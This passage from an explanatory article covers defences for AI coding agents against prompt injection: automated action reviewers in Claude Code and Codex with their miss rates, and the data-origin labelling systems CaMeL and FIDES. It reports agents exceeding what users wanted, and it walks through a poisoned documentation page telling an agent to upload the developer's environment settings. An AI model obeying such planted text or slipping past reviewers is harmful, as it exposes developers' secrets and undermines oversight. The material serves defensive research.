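Automatic review addresses fatigue by having a model make the decision instead of the developer. If the developer has turned the feature on, Codex uses it only when the agent asks to go beyond its sandbox. OpenAI calls this a change of reviewer rather than a grant of permission, because the sandbox's limits don't change. Claude Code's reviewer covers more, including most shell commands, web requests and calls to outside tools, but not file reads or ordinary edits inside the project.

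Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the reviewer receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the results of those calls or the agent's explanations. A planted instruction in a web page therefore can't reach the reviewer directly, and a misled agent can't persuade it with explanations. The reviewer can judge an attempt to upload a file of passwords without knowing which page suggested it. However, it can't check facts that appear only in a tool result, such as whether the agent looked up a job number or made it up.

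Review happens in two stages. A quick check blocks anything doubtful, and a slower one reconsiders those blocks. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic's staff, the two stages together wrongly blocked 0.4%. They missed 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to steal data and 17% of 52 real cases in which the agent had gone further than the user wanted. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for these could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had agreed to the action.

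These figures describe an earlier version of the reviewer. Apollo Research, a British AI safety company, later inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic used Apollo's findings to strengthen the reviewer, and its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. Among attacks that Anthropic had never received, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed.

A separate test compared products. Trajectory Labs, which Anthropic commissioned, ran 72 indirect injection scenarios ten times each in July 2026.

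| Harness and model | Success without review | Success with automatic review |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, latest models | 0.09% on average | 0% |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 19.03% | 5.83% |

The Claude result is good for users but is weak evidence of how well the reviewer works, because the models resisted almost every attack without it. The Codex result is more informative, since review prevented about 70% of the attacks that succeeded without it. The scenarios also barely tested Codex's sandbox, because they used browser tools from an MCP server, which the sandbox doesn't cover. OpenAI has since released a new version of its reviewer, so the current rate may differ.

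Anthropic also compared real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of the sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own modes, so differences in their work could explain part of the gap.

Claude Code also checks a task when the main agent delegates it, to stop relabelled text from passing as the user's consent. It checks the subagent's actions again when the results come back, but at that point it only adds a warning. But He and colleagues found that delegation attacks could still succeed under automatic review.

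Anthropic's documentation says that auto mode reduces permission prompts but "does not guarantee safety", and advises people to review sensitive operations themselves. The automated reviewer is a much better default than a tired person, but its decisions can vary, so an attacker who fails on one machine can try again on another. A sandbox that denies network access applies the same rule on every machine.

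### Tracking where data came from

Sandboxes and reviewers mostly allow or block an action based on what it does. Under information-flow control, the harness also labels each piece of data by its origin, carries the label along when the agent uses the data, and checks the label before the agent acts.

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues described in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), combines these labels with a plan made in advance:

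1. One model reads the user's request, but no retrieved text, and writes a short program that calls the necessary tools.
2. If the program needs something from an outside text, such as a date in an email, it passes the text to a second model that can't call any tools.
3. As the program runs, the harness records where each value came from and who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, ordinary code checks those records against a policy.

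A planted instruction can still corrupt a value, for example by giving a false date, but it can't add a step to the program. CaMeL's developers tested it on AgentDojo, a benchmark of office tasks with simulated email, banking, travel and chat accounts. In their revised paper, CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees in force, compared with 84% for the same kind of agent without the defence.

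FIDES, which Manuel Costa and colleagues at Microsoft also described in 2025, is closer to how coding agents work, because its planning model can choose new steps as results arrive. It stores untrusted results in variables that the planner can pass on without reading. To get a fact from one of them, the planner can query a separate model for an answer in a restricted form, such as yes or no, which leaves very little room for an instruction. On AgentDojo, its policy checks also stopped planted actions, but the agent completed fewer legitimate tasks.

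Both designs combine labels cautiously, as the scanner SCS does. Let *i*(*v*) be the trust label of a value *v*, and let *R*(*v*) be the set of people and services allowed to read it. If the agent produces *c* from *a* and *b*, then:

*i*(*c*) = trusted only if *i*(*a*) and *i*(*b*) are both trusted

*R*(*c*) = *R*(*a*) ∩ *R*(*b*)

A summary of a trusted file and an untrusted web page is untrusted, and only those allowed to read both sources may read the summary.

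AgentDojo probably understates how much such limits would hinder a programmer. In many office tasks, such as finding an invoice and paying it, the user's request already determines the steps, but a coding agent chooses most of its steps based on what it has just read.

### The failing test with labels

Suppose the failing test involves a library function, and the documentation plugin's search tool returns a page about it. The page correctly says that the function needs a newer version of the library. Someone has also edited the page to include an instruction to upload the developer's environment settings to an outside address whenever a test fails.

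The harness applies two rules. The destination rule lets the agent send data only to someone allowed to read it. The origin rule lets the agent install software or contact a new server only if the decision to do so depends entirely on trusted text.

| Step | Label on the result | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| The developer types "fix the failing test" | Trusted | None needed |
| The agent runs the tests | Untrusted, because contributors worded the errors | Allowed, because the request calls for it |
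| It opens the source file named in an error | Untrusted, readable by anyone | Allowed, because reading changes nothing |
| It searches for the library function | Untrusted, because a stranger wrote the page | Allowed, because the query contains only public code |
| It tries to upload the environment settings | None | Blocked by both rules |
| It tries to install the newer library | None | Blocked by the origin rule |
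| It edits the source file | Untrusted | Allowed, because version control can undo the edit |
| It runs the tests again | Untrusted | Allowed in a sandbox without network access |

The origin rule blocked both the theft and the correct fix. In each case, a page written by a stranger led the agent to contact a server, and the labels don't distinguish the two. A stricter policy that required every action to be based on trusted text would be worse, because it would stop the agent from even editing the source file after reading the error message.

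Dropping the origin rule would allow the upgrade. The destination rule would still block the upload, since only the developer may read the environment settings. But a planted page could recommend a malicious library, much as Abutbul's plugin supplied an altered copy of httpx. The developer could instead keep a list of approved libraries, which would allow the upgrade if the list included the library and the version was acceptable.

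Otherwise the harness has to ask the developer. Labels can make the prompt more useful by letting it state that an outside page proposed the installation and show the relevant sentence. They would also let the harness ask only about the few actions that break a rule. In Anthropic's experiment, though, people missed most dangerous commands even early in a session, so fewer prompts alone won't make them reliable reviewers. The experiment didn't test whether showing the origin would help.

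### When a skill supplies the plan

Schmotz and colleagues objected to deriving the permitted steps from the user's request, and their objection applies to CaMeL. A planner given only the request "fix the failing test" can't include a step from a skill it hasn't opened.

If the harness marks the skill as trusted, a malicious publisher can write the plan and satisfy the origin rule. If the harness marks it as untrusted, the agent can read the skill but can't carry out its more consequential steps, which may be why the developer installed it. A marketplace review could justify trusting a particular skill, but the protection would then depend on the quality of the review.

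The harness could instead give each skill its own limited permissions. It might let the documentation skill add searches to the plan, but not installations or uploads. Metere's list of declared capabilities could define these permissions if the developer, as well as the publisher, had to agree to it. A malicious skill could still misuse the permissions it was granted, but it couldn't use the developer's other permissions.

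These defences work only if labels stay attached to text when it moves. Li and colleagues describe a source by its content, role and scope. A harness could also record the text's origin, with a rule that copying the text could never give it a more trusted one. A note that the agent wrote from a web page would then still count as web text a week later, even if the harness loaded it in the developer role. A delegated task would also keep the origin of its text, so neither the subagent nor a reviewer would have to treat it as the developer's own request.

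Keeping the labels accurate is difficult because a language model mixes everything it reads. Once the agent has opened one untrusted file, a cautious system treats everything the agent writes afterwards as untrusted too. In a coding session, this could happen within the first few steps. Restricted answers like those in FIDES can slow the spread of the untrusted label. For example, the harness could ask a separate model to read an error message and pick one file from a list of the project's files. The model might pick the wrong file, but its answer couldn't contain a command. This works less well when the agent needs the full text of a file to change it.

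Authorisation can also depend on the task, since labels show who proposed an action but not whether it suits the task. An agent asked to fix a test could be allowed to edit the project and run tests, while one asked to publish a release could be allowed to upload to one named registry. These permissions would end with the task, unlike a saved allow rule.

Claude Code already does some of this for network access. When its sandbox and auto mode are both on, the agent names the hosts that a command needs, and the reviewer considers them together with the command. If the reviewer approves, Anthropic says, only that command can reach those hosts, and only while it runs. This permission is much narrower than a saved rule. However, a misled agent could name an attacker's host, and the decision would then depend on how the reviewer interprets the user's request.

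A fixed policy avoids that guess. The company that hired a consultancy to maintain its tests could let the consultancy's skill send test logs, but nothing else, to the consultancy's server until the contract ends. The company that found the same skill in a marketplace would have no such rule, so its harness would block the upload.
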